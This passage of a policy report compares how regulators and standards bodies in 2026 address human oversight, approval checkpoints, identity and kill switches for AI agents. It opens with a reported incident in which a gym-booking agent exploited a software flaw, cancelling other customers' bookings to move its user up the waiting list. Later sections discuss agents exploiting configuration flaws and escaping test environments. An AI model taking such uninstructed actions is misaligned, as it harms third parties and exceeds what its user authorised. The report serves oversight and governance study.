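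Accounts differ on what Andrew requested. Sharma says he asked whether the agent could move him up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says he asked it to do so. The difference affects how far the agent exceeded its instructions, though in neither account did Andrew ask it to remove anyone. The agent's test of the flaw affected another customer. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* quotes the agent as saying that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1".

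ABC News reported the incident on 10 August, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published a note about it the next day. ASD treats it as an example of specification gaming, because the agent advanced the user's goal in a way he had not intended or explicitly approved. ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority. It also recommends having a human review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly when the agent may interact with outside services or other users.

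The advice to choose low-risk tasks would not have prevented this incident, because booking a gym class seems low-risk. The harm came from one action within the task. An approval checkpoint before any change to another person's booking would have helped, if the software enforced it and clearly explained the effect of the change. A general request for approval to "update the waiting list" might not have alerted Andrew to the problem.

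The gym's booking software was also at fault because it let one customer cancel another's reservation. Andrew could limit what his agent did, but he could not fix that flaw. ASD therefore also advises developers of online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and use appropriate authentication. It warns that agents might find and exploit such flaws quickly and on a large scale. The gym should have checked that each user was allowed to cancel the booking, whether the request came from a person or an agent.

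The agent told Andrew what it had done, so he could at least try to correct the mistake. If it had reported only that he was now third, he might never have known that another customer had lost a place. The report did not limit the harm, however, so the case supports the agencies' preference for approval before an irreversible action, even when an agent reports its actions accurately.

### How industry received the guidance

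Early commentary on the joint guidance came mainly from law firms, the trade press and consultants, and little of it openly criticised the advice as too cautious. *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, praises the agencies' approach as thoughtful and pragmatic, and contrasts it with Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast. Forrester expects public and private organisations to adopt the guidance.

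Businesses may still find it difficult to accept the agencies' recommendation to restrict agents to low-risk tasks. Crowell & Moring cite a prediction by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years, and such rapid adoption makes a strict limit less likely to hold. They also report that only 13% of organisations believe they have adequate governance for their agents, which is a good reason for the agencies to recommend a strict limit.

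Forrester comes closest to criticising the guidance as too general. It says the agencies' account of immature evaluation methods is an admission that general guidance "has inherent limits", and offers its own framework, AEGIS, to supply the practical detail it says they leave out. AEGIS contains 39 controls, including mandatory approval for actions with irreversible effects. Forrester has a commercial interest in finding this gap, and the agencies were discussing the weaknesses of security tests, not of their own recommendations. The complaint is still partly fair, because the agencies list dozens of practices without ranking them or defining the risk levels their approval rules depend on.

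Those omissions could become more important if governments turn the advice into requirements. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Joint Guidance on AI Agent Security Carves a Path to International Standards* presents the guidance as a sign that governments now expect more of companies, while formal standards develop slowly. Crowell & Moring think the guidance may influence the security rules that the US Department of Defense is preparing for the AI it buys. Companies following voluntary advice can decide for themselves what "high-stakes" means, but a government supplier would need to know exactly which actions require a human's approval.

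## Standards work at NIST and Australia's standard for government agencies

Organisations usually look to technical standards for exact definitions and tested methods. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does much of this work. It is a federal agency that publishes standards and guidelines but does not regulate companies. In 2026 NIST mostly asked questions about AI agents and made only a few recommendations. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has already published a standard for the agents that the Australian government uses.

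### What NIST asked industry

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued a request for information on securing AI agents, with replies due by 9 March. The request made no recommendations. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), CAISI asked about weaknesses specific to agents, secure development, monitoring and incident response. It also asked how organisations supervise agents, escalate problems and assign accountability.

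The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for digital identity, said in its reply that people expect fine-grained results from the systems that manage identity and access, but that those systems are still maturing. The online shop, for example, may want its refund agent to open only the order in dispute, but its access system can only grant or refuse access to all orders.

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists its three pillars:

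- helping industry develop standards for agents, and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies
- supporting open-source protocols that a wider community develops and maintains
- researching agent security and identity

The initiative is mainly about adoption. NIST worries that companies will hesitate to use agents that they do not trust or that cannot work with other systems. The research on identity directly affects human oversight, which is not a separate pillar.

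CAISI also planned online listening sessions, starting in April, to find out what prevents organisations in finance, health care and education from adopting AI. Applicants had to submit examples from their own experience. Pillsbury advised financial firms to take part because NIST's frameworks, though not binding, often influence supervisors and procurement rules.

### Proving who approved an action

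NIST's most detailed questions are about identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which partners with companies to build working examples of security technology. NIST accepted comments on the concept paper from 5 February to 2 April.

The project would cover identification, authentication and authorisation. In the shop, identification means distinguishing the refund agent from other software and employees. Authentication means proving that a request comes from that agent, and authorisation means deciding what the agent may do.

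Two of NIST's questions concern approval checkpoints. It asks how to link an agent's identity to a person's so that a human in the loop can authorise an action, and how to trace actions back to that authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny. Suppose the refund agent uses an employee's login. The payment log will show that she sent £400 to a customer, but not whether she approved the payment or the agent made it without her. If the agent has its own identity, the log can record its request and her approval separately.

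NIST also asks how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. A related question is how to handle data that becomes more sensitive when an agent combines it. For example, an employee may be allowed to see customers' delivery addresses and holiday dates separately, but that permission may not extend to a list of customers whose homes will be empty next week.

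Booth and colleagues name several existing standards that the project might use.

| Standard | What it could do for an agent |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connect the agent to tools and data in a consistent way |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Grant access through digital tokens |
| OpenID Connect | Confirm the identity of a user or agent |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running software a cryptographic identity |
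| SCIM | Create, update and withdraw identities across several systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Enforce detailed access rules that can change after an event |

These standards could help enforce a rule that refunds above £50 need approval, but the shop would still have to choose the £50.

The project would focus on agents inside an organisation, where the organisation has more control. NIST may address external agents from untrusted sources later, so the project would not at first help the shop deal with a customer's personal agent that demands a refund.

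Booth and colleagues say the project will eventually produce a practice guide with an example built in NIST's laboratories from commercial products, but they also say the project depends on the comments they receive. NIST has since announced a summary of those comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which still gives the status as "Soliciting Comments".

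### NIST's warning about too many approvals

NIST began to give advice in August 2026 with a blog post, *Back to the Future*, that draws on the comments. The post tells organisations not to let agents share people's passwords, and to give each agent its own identity, tied to the user or system that operates it. An agent's credentials should be short-lived and narrowly limited. A developer who runs an agent on a laptop should confine it to a sandbox or similarly restricted environment, because an agent with the developer's account can impersonate the developer.

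The post is more sceptical about human oversight. NIST understands why organisations want to ask a person whenever an agent needs a new tool or data source, but warns that relying on this too heavily creates a severe risk of "consent fatigue". It compares the problem to an attack in which a criminal with a stolen password sends the victim repeated login requests until the victim approves one. An agent that asks too often can also get its user into the habit of clicking "allow", even when nobody is attacking. The log will then show a human approval for every action, even though the human didn't consider any of them.

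NIST is arguing by analogy here and gives no measurement of how many requests are too many, but it shares IMDA's concern about tired reviewers.

NIST raises a second problem with asking people for input. MCP lets an agent ask its user questions during a task. This helps when the agent needs to know which of two orders a customer means, but an agent could also use it to ask for a password and then act as the user. The protocol includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way.

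NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance, as a possible remedy. An employee could approve one plan to read an order, check the delivery record and refund up to £30, instead of answering three separate requests. The plan would need to be backed by a system-level limit, or the agent could depart from it when it met something unexpected. NIST describes flight plans as an emerging practice and acknowledges that standards for human approval may not yet exist.

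Readers who commented on the post questioned how far identity can solve the problem. One pointed out that a person grants authority at a particular moment, but the agent may later switch tools or delegate to another agent. Another argued that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. The refund agent, for example, may have valid permission to pay £50 and still pay it to a customer whose kettle is not faulty.

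A third reader commented that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and others are working on standards for agent "harnesses", the software that connects a model to tools and constrains it. The reader did not name a published standard, so the comment is at best evidence of work in progress.

On 27 October, NIST followed the August post with a second in the same blog series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). A post in this series has less standing than a NIST guideline.

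### Control overlays for agents

Many organisations already use SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, this can involve selecting controls, modifying them, adding guidance and setting values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, if a control requires an organisation to review permissions regularly, an overlay for agents could specify how often.

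NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents that work together. It defines both kinds of system by their ability to make decisions and act with limited human supervision. Like the framework from Singapore's GovTech, the overlays would let an organisation reuse a set of controls instead of starting again with every agent.

Neither overlay is ready. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a January outline, puts the volume on agents last in a series of five, which NIST expects to finish in 2027. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as "proposed use cases" on 20 October 2026. NIST therefore does not yet have a catalogue of controls that specifies when an agent needs approval or how an organisation should roll back the agent's actions.

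The new title of that page comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directs federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Older documents keep their names. "SI agent" in a recent NIST text means the same as "AI agent" in earlier ones.

### Preparing for an agent that exceeds its instructions

NIST's most concrete recommendations deal with incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision,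 but the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls and measures may define the agent's task or protect human oversight, and they count even if the operator didn't state them explicitly. A near-miss is an event that had a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

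The agencies don't count an action as "uninstructed" if the agent was obeying a prompt injection, because an adversary directed it. The fraud against the procurement agent in the joint guidance would therefore be an ordinary cyber security incident. If the agent got round a payment limit to settle an overdue invoice, with no attacker involved, that would be a control incident. The loss could be the same either way, but the company would need to look for an intruder in the first case and re-examine its own agent in the second.

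The agencies recommend giving agents clear instructions about the scope of a task, but they do not rely on instructions alone. They advise organisations to:

- limit the agent's access to what the task needs
- restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and route them through a monitored gateway
- use infrastructure once and then discard it, where possible
- decide in advance how to respond to particular situations, and automate the enforcement
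- build ways to block, contain or terminate the agent's activity quickly

The organisation should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes and security flaws, so people should test the controls before relying on them. Most workplace permissions rest on a weaker assumption, because an employee who notices an unlocked folder will often leave it alone.

After a shutdown, the agencies want the organisation to verify and strengthen its containment before the agent resumes work. They also list clean recovery baselines (trusted versions from which to restore a system) among the usual preparations for an incident. None of the ten headings covers human approval before an action. That is understandable for agents that work for long periods with little supervision, but it makes the practices less useful to a company deciding which refunds an employee should check.

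### Who has to follow the Australian addendum

The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the Australian Government on digital strategy, policy and standards, announced its general AI technical standard on 31 July 2025 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). The *Australian Government AI technical standard* runs to 102 pages and, according to Information Age, contains 42 "statements" that cover a system's life from design to retirement. It applies to agencies that develop or buy AI products, including tools for administrative decisions (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Transformation Agency adopted technical standard for government’s use of Artificial Intelligence*).

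The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* on 4 June 2026. Government agencies that explore, develop or use agentic AI are "expected to apply" the addendum together with the general standard, all of whose requirements still hold. For example, an agency whose new system is an agent still needs the general standard's plans for rollback and business continuity.

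The DTA calls the addendum best-practice guidance but divides its criteria into things agencies "must" do and things they "should" do. Because the addendum is not legislation, an agency that disregards a "must" fails to meet the government's standard but does not necessarily break the law. Private companies have no duty to follow the addendum, although if a company sells an agent to the government, its contract may include the addendum's terms.

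### What Australian agencies must do and should do

The addendum contains eight new statements, which the DTA breaks down into 25 criteria. The table shows how strongly the DTA words the criteria most relevant to human oversight.

| Measure | Wording |
|---|---|
| Make a human accountable for decisions that result from the system | Must |
| Keep a human in the loop or on the loop | Must |
| Give each agent a unique identity and only the access it requires | Must |
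| Design fail-safes, such as automatic rollback | Must |
| Set minimum technical requirements for kill switches | Must |
| Monitor agents continuously | Must |
| Maintain approvals for high-impact tools | Should |
| Build in safeguards so that agents cannot bypass approvals | Should |
| Set up a central "control tower" to monitor all agents | Should |

With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while people watch and intervene when needed, much like Singapore's human over the loop. The Digital Transformation Agency gives this model as an example of suitable oversight but does not say which uses need a human in the loop instead.

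The Digital Transformation Agency asks for human review at key stages and for ways to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. But if an agency uses an agent to check grant applications and make payments, an officer who can only intervene may not notice a mistaken payment until it has gone through. An approval checkpoint would hold the payment until an officer had reviewed it.

The addendum comes closest to a checkpoint in its criterion on tools, where the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) says agencies should maintain approvals for high-impact tools. The payment system would clearly be one. Because the DTA only recommends these approvals, it is firmer about being able to stop an agent than about making it wait for approval.

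Some requirements worded with "must" still leave agencies room for choice. The lists of measures for accountability and monitoring begin with "This may include", so an agency could treat the items as suggestions. The list that contains kill switches and rollback begins with "This includes", which is harder to read as optional.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) says in its announcement that agents remain under the "continuous supervision" of authorised staff, who can monitor them in real time, adjust their actions, and pause or stop them. The DTA also expects agencies to use agents for high-volume work, where IMDA considers constant supervision impractical, so software will have to do much of the monitoring. The DTA describes a control tower that would collect data on every agent in real time and could recommend or automate a response to an incident.

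The addendum's introduction describes using kill switches and rollback to halt an agent quickly, contain the harm and restore the last known safe state. The DTA leaves each agency to set the minimum requirements for its own kill switch, such as who may use it and how fast it must work, so two agencies running the same product could set quite different requirements.

The Digital Transformation Agency extends an existing requirement of the general standard to cover the processes, memory, tools and logs of an agent that is being retired. The agency retiring the agent must shut down the processes securely, and remove or repurpose the tools and logs. It should first copy any records it needs to keep. Otherwise, the evidence may be gone if an applicant challenges a refused grant a year later.

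The Digital Transformation Agency's addendum also bars agencies from moving beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed the quality, governance and security of their data and judged it fit for the agent's level of autonomy. Records with some missing addresses may be good enough for an agent that drafts letters for an officer, but not for one that sends them. The addendum then requires agencies to test whether the agent stays within its constraints and access controls, chooses the right tools and gives them accurate information.

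The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) suggests explaining an agent's decisions by recording the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out. This suggestion needs caution because, as IMDA warns, the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The DTA also suggests keeping audit logs that trace the agent's use of tools and outside data. An officer reviewing a refused grant would do better to start with these logs, because they record what the agent did.

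### A programme of work and a set of instructions

NIST is trying to develop methods that many organisations and products can share, and is consulting industry before settling on them. These methods could eventually give companies a tested way to prove which person approved which action. For now, NIST offers companies that use agents advice on identity and incidents, but no rule about which actions need approval.

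The DTA had a narrower audience than NIST, Australian government agencies, and could give it instructions sooner. Its addendum gives officials a list to work through now, but some of its requirements are still hard to meet well. For instance, agencies must give every agent its own identity and suitable credentials, while NIST is still working out how to apply identity standards to agents. An agency that builds its own solution this year may have to replace it when common standards arrive.

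## Guidance from financial, consumer and other national regulators

Technical standards for agents may take years to develop, but brokerages and shops already have legal duties to their customers. Financial and consumer regulators have mostly responded to agents by explaining how those duties apply when an agent does the work. China's government has issued a policy specifically on agents, including which decisions people should still make.

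### A brokerage's duty to supervise

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees brokerage firms in the United States, and its rules bind its member firms. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision, tailored to its business. Firms built these systems mainly to check on their staff, for example by reviewing brokers' emails and trades.

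In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA applies its existing rules to AI. It says the rules are meant to be technologically neutral, and that generative AI can affect a firm's duties on supervision, communications, record-keeping and fair dealing. If a brokerage's AI agent emails a client misleading information about a fund, those duties still apply even though no employee wrote the email.

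The same reasoning applies when a firm relies on generative AI to supervise. FINRA suggests that the firm's procedures consider the model's reliability and accuracy. For example, a brokerage that has one agent writing emails and another checking them would want evidence that the second agent catches misleading statements. The ICO left open how to check such supervisor agents, but FINRA at least makes the firm responsible for doing so.

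FINRA devotes one page of the report to agents. It warns that general-purpose agents may lack the industry knowledge that complex tasks require, and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors. An agent rewarded for commission income, for instance, might recommend trades that clients don't need. FINRA published further observations on 27 January 2026, noting that agents lack human judgement and tacit knowledge, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). An agent might, for example, carry out a client's sudden request to sell everything, which a broker who has known the client for years might question.

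In its 2025 report, FINRA mostly gave firms questions to consider. It suggested some answers in its next annual report, published on 7 December 2026 (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*).

| Question for firms in December 2025 | Suggested practice in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| How to monitor an agent's access to systems and its handling of data | Give the agent narrow access to systems |
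| How to track an agent's actions and decisions | Keep detailed logs of its activity |
| How to restrict an agent's behaviour, actions or decisions | Keep it out of systems for trading, payments and changes to accounts, and make clear who can shut it down |

FINRA had also asked where to put a human in the loop. That question matters less if the agent cannot trade, pay or change an account, because a person has to take those actions anyway. The agent could research a bond, compare it with the client's holdings and draft an order, but a broker would have to place it.

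Keeping agents out of these systems also limits what a thief could do. FINRA has seen a notable increase in account takeovers, and Almazora reports that criminals increasingly use brokers' logins to platforms that give access to every account the broker handles. An agent working under a broker's login could reach the same accounts, so anyone who hijacked it could trade in all of them.

These practices are suggestions. A firm may still let an agent trade, but it would have to be able to show that its supervision was reasonable for a system with that much power. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. That figure is not limited to agents, which FINRA still describes as an emerging risk.

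### Singapore's automatic checks on financial agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has supported a different approach to payments. It first consulted on general Guidelines on AI Risk Management from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. The draft sets out what MAS expects of the financial institutions it supervises, and covers AI agents as well as other generative AI (Ang and Samynathan, *Fintech 2026*, 2026).

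The draft MAS guidelines build on the existing responsibilities of a bank's leaders. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risk, and wants controls throughout a system's life. A board could not leave engineers to decide alone what an agent may do. MAS guidelines are not legislation, but *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes actions that institutions "will have to implement" once the guidelines are in force. MAS had not finalised the guidelines when Fintech News Singapore reported that they would cover agentic AI.

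On 3 July 2026, MAS, several financial institutions and technology companies published a white paper specifically about agents, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Its premise is that agents carry out financial tasks too fast for people to intervene in practice, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. Institutions therefore need safeguards that work while an agent is running and keep it within mandates and risk limits they have set in advance. The main safeguard is a series of checkpoints that validate an agent's actions before it carries them out, according to MLex's *Singapore sets AI agent safeguards for banks, financial-services firms* (2026).

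If the agent really is too fast for people, software has to do most of this checking. For example, a finance director might allow a company's treasury agent to make transfers of up to $1 million between the company's own accounts. Software would check each transfer against that mandate and block any that broke it. The director would use judgement in setting the mandate but would not see each transfer.

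Such a check would stop a payment to a stranger, but the agent could still empty the account that pays tomorrow's salaries unless the director had included a minimum balance in the mandate. The quality of the oversight therefore depends on how well someone predicted what could go wrong.

MAS released SAFR as a voluntary industry framework, with pilots and tests still to come. According to MLex, its intended uses include payments, treasury, wealth management and client engagement. FINRA could therefore tell a firm operating in the United States and Singapore that its agent should have no access to payments, while MAS could tell the same firm that the agent may make payments if software checks each one first. FINRA's advice is safer until the pilots show how well the checks work, but it removes much of the reason for having a payment agent.

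### A shop's responsibility for its agent

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. The guidance says a business is responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. If an online shop's agent tells a customer that they can't return a faulty sale item, the shop has misled that customer just as if an employee had said it.

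The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but it explains consumer law that is. A business that breaks that law may have to compensate customers, and the CMA can now fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. This power applies equally to the conduct of agents and of people, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026).

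Consumer law also covers decisions too minor to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR or its UK replacement, such as refusing a refund on a kettle. If the kettle is faulty, the customer has statutory rights whatever it cost, and the shop breaks the law if its AI agent does not honour them.

In an example about a refund agent, the CMA advises that someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. The reviewer should check that each decision reflects the nature of the request and any differences in time limits or amounts. A customer with a faulty kettle has different rights from one who has changed their mind, and the shop's own terms may allow extra time for returns. An agent that treated every request as a change of mind would wrongly refuse some.

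An approval checkpoint on the payment tool would not catch this error. If an employee has to approve every refund above £50, they see the refunds the agent proposes but not the requests it has refused. The checkpoint protects the shop's money, but the shop also needs to review refusals to protect customers.

The CMA tells businesses to have a human in the loop who is "actively checking" that the agent makes correct decisions. Its examples are regular reviews of conversations, complaints and feedback, which happen after the agent has replied, so it does not seem to require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. A shop could reasonably conclude that it may let the agent answer routine questions and check a sample later. The CMA does not say how large the sample should be or how often to take one.

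If a review finds a problem, the CMA wants the business to act quickly, particularly if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. It suggests refining the agent's prompts or workflows. It does not mention pausing the agent in the meantime, though that may be the only way to stop an agent that is wrongly refusing refund claims from refusing others. A shop with this problem would also do better to build its returns period into the refund software than to rely on a reworded prompt.

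The CMA also gives customers a small part in oversight. It says a business should tell people they are dealing with an agent if knowing this might affect their decisions. When an agent searches for the cheapest deals, the business should also disclose how much of the market it looked at. A customer who knows the agent compared only six energy suppliers can decide whether to look further.

### What companies told UK regulators

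The CMA, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In its *Call for Views*, open until 6 November 2025, the forum asked companies, academics and civil society groups about the risks and opportunities of agentic AI. It drew on the responses in a foresight paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, published on 31 March 2026. The forum warns readers not to take the paper as a sign of any member's current or future policy.

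On 10 April, the DRCF (2026) summarised what it had learned from companies. Its chief executive, Kate Jones, said that agents "operate at machine pace while assurance runs at human speed". One proposed solution is to release an agent's capabilities in steps and monitor them in real time, which is similar to the advice of the six cyber security agencies.

A newer idea, which the forum calls "intent-expiry", is that an agent's permission ends when its task is done. Suppose a customer lets an agent read her payslips and bank statements to find her a mortgage. Her permission would end once she had the mortgage. Without that limit, the agent might still be reading her statements a year later and applying for other loans it inferred she wanted.

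This works well for a task with an obvious end, but a request to keep household bills low doesn't have one. For longer tasks, the forum suggests prominent requests to renew consent. Too many of these could cause the consent fatigue that NIST warns about, so an agent might ask only when it is about to do something the customer did not originally mention.

Companies also wanted tiers of liability, because responsibility is split when a supplier's agent works inside another company's systems. They suggested "Know-Your-Agent" checks and contracts written in software that could track each party's duties and trigger a kill switch. Tiers might help a shop and its supplier decide who pays for a mistake, but they would not change the shop's obligations to its customers, since the CMA holds the shop responsible whoever supplied the agent.

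Companies asked for duties that depend on what a system does and how much autonomy it has, regardless of its label. According to IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI*, the forum found that organisations wanted greater clarity but no primary legislation specific to agents. Companies that sell or use agents have an interest in giving that answer. The forum's later *Call for Input* (2026), which closed on 2 September, asked which risks consumers are prepared to tolerate in exchange for the benefits of AI.

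### China's three kinds of decision

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the two national bodies responsible for economic planning and industry jointly issued guidelines on agents, as Xinhua reported in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The newsletter Geopolitechs published an English translation of these Implementation Opinions in *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Much of this policy document sets out work for officials and companies, such as researching regulations and exploring a platform where developers could register their agents.

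The main provision on human oversight distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Someone planning a holiday might choose the destination herself, require the agent to ask before it books anything, and let it compare prices without asking. The Opinions also say users must keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them.

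The Opinions do not specify which decisions belong in which group. Geopolitechs asks whether an agent could make payments, delete files, submit government forms or approve loans, and expects regulators to face questions about such features. The user's final say over autonomous actions is also hard to guarantee. If an agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket, the user cannot reverse the purchase when she learns of it. A developer could solve this by letting the agent act alone only when the user can undo the result.

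How strictly the authorities supervise an agent will depend on where people use it. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the sector's regulator will decide which uses to allow, and may require regulatory filings, testing and product recalls. For everyday office work and entertainment, the government intends to rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

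Recalls are unusual in guidance on agents. A kill switch lets a hospital stop its own faulty agent, while a recall could withdraw the agent from every hospital that uses it, including those that have not yet noticed the fault.

Geopolitechs describes China's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts think fears of agents escaping control are overstated, because people can still impose hard limits through computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. These measures are sensible, but they rely on software that may have flaws, like the one that helped OpenAI's models escape their testing environment.

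Some of the work that the Opinions called for has begun. In June, China introduced its first national standard for connecting agents, which includes a system of digital identities, as Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent launched a convention on self-discipline, led by a research institute under the industry ministry. The convention is an industry pledge rather than a regulator's rule. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight commitments, including security, user protection and better internal oversight. Four of them are about connecting agents or spreading their use.

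Rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. They are separate from the May policy on agents and did not bring it into force. Before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised features in their Doubao and Qwen assistants, according to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026).

China's courts could also influence how much autonomy companies give their agents. Under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the official commentary calls for more care from developers and providers, relative to users, as a system becomes more autonomous. A company that removes approval checkpoints to make its agent more convenient could therefore find it harder to blame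 the user if the agent buys the wrong ticket.

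## Where the documents agree and where they differ

Four of the texts give advice that any organisation could use on agents: IMDA's framework, the ICO's report, AEPD's guide, and the joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies. None creates new legal duties, although the ICO and AEPD, as data-protection authorities, also explain binding law. The ICO describes its report as "early thoughts", so the UK column in the table contains more observations than recommendations.

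| Measure | Singapore | UK | Spain | Six cyber agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools and access | Least privilege, enforced outside the model where possible | Only the data that the purpose requires | A list of approved services, with limits for each process | Least privilege, with a fresh check for each request |
| Approval before high-impact or irreversible actions | Yes, at checkpoints the organisation defines | Mentions spending limits as a feature of current agents | Yes, with almost the same list as Singapore | Yes, though several agents may approve moderate-stakes actions |
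| Gradual rollout | By user, tool and system | Reports that some of those consulted suggest it | Lower-risk processes first | In phases, with less autonomy after failures |
| Monitoring during the task | Alerts and anomaly detection, with some human review | May need a separate monitoring system | Alerts that pass control to a person | Several independent monitors, which also cover internal reasoning |
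| Means of stopping the agent | Halt it, terminate it or take it offline | The monitoring system could intervene | Circuit breakers | Live interruption and automatic pauses |
| Rollback | Reversibility counts in the risk assessment | Correction of inaccurate personal data | Consider making some actions reversible; restore earlier versions | Reverse actions after the task; restore earlier versions |
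| Checks on the human reviewers | Override rates, response times and unusual reviewers | Asks how people can intervene meaningfully | Regular audits of competence, independence and time | Tests of whether agents can bypass approval, but not of reviewers' attention |

The advice on rollback is the least developed. Restoring an earlier version of the software does not recover a payment or reopen a closed account, and none of the four documents explains how to reverse such actions.

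The documents agree partly because AEPD drew on Singapore's framework. The six agencies do not list the framework among their resources, so their agreement with it is more likely to be independent. But all four texts refer to work on agent threats by the Open Web Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation, and least privilege was a standard security rule long before language models existed.

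### Access limits first, approval second

All four bodies want organisations to restrict what an agent can reach, and most of them reserve human approval for actions that are costly or hard to undo. Their shared reason is mostly that each approval takes up someone's time, whereas a limit built into a payment tool applies to every refund automatically. If only 40 of the online shop's 2,000 daily complaints involve large sums, one employee could spend five minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours.

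Two companies in IMDA's framework apply this reasoning in different ways. Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by the OCBC group, uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. The agents extract information, write the draft and check it, but they start only when a predefined workflow triggers them and have no authority to make decisions. A human reviews each memo before the bank acts on it, which gives the bank a chance to catch errors.

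MSD, the pharmaceutical company, ranks its agents on five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light governance process, while those at the highest may need a review of how they fit into the company's systems. MSD is also building software that enforces its policies while an agent runs, and wants it in place before enabling higher levels of autonomy. If an agent comes as part of a vendor's product, MSD by default confines it to that product, because it may not have been thoroughly tested across several platforms.

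Access limits can block actions that a task does not need, but some risky actions are necessary. A refund agent, for example, has to be able to pay customers. Someone has to decide when to involve a person in these actions, and the bodies begin to disagree about when that should be.

### Using agents beyond low-risk tasks

Only the six agencies tell organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and even they probably mean this as a starting point. Taken literally, the restriction would rule out several uses that IMDA presents as good practice. IMDA calls Terminal 3's payroll process "high stakes in nature" and describes recruitment, where X0PA's agents work, as a high-impact domain.

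The data-protection authorities set no such limit. AEPD wants people to intervene more closely as the risk rises, and says irrational rejection of agents can be as harmful as uncritical acceptance. The ICO expects that some organisations may use agents to manage health records, and reminds them of the stricter legal conditions for sensitive data. It reports that some experts oppose developing fully autonomous AI, but does not take a side.

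The bodies disagree partly because they assess risk at different points. IMDA asks whether the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its limits is tolerable. A payroll agent that has no access to salaries and cannot exceed a monthly ceiling might pass that test. The agencies start with the task and have less confidence in the limits, because they think current evaluation methods cannot reliably validate an agent's security. They also write for critical infrastructure, where a failure can affect far more people than one company's customers, while IMDA wants its framework to help organisations adopt agents with greater confidence.

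### Agents that check other agents

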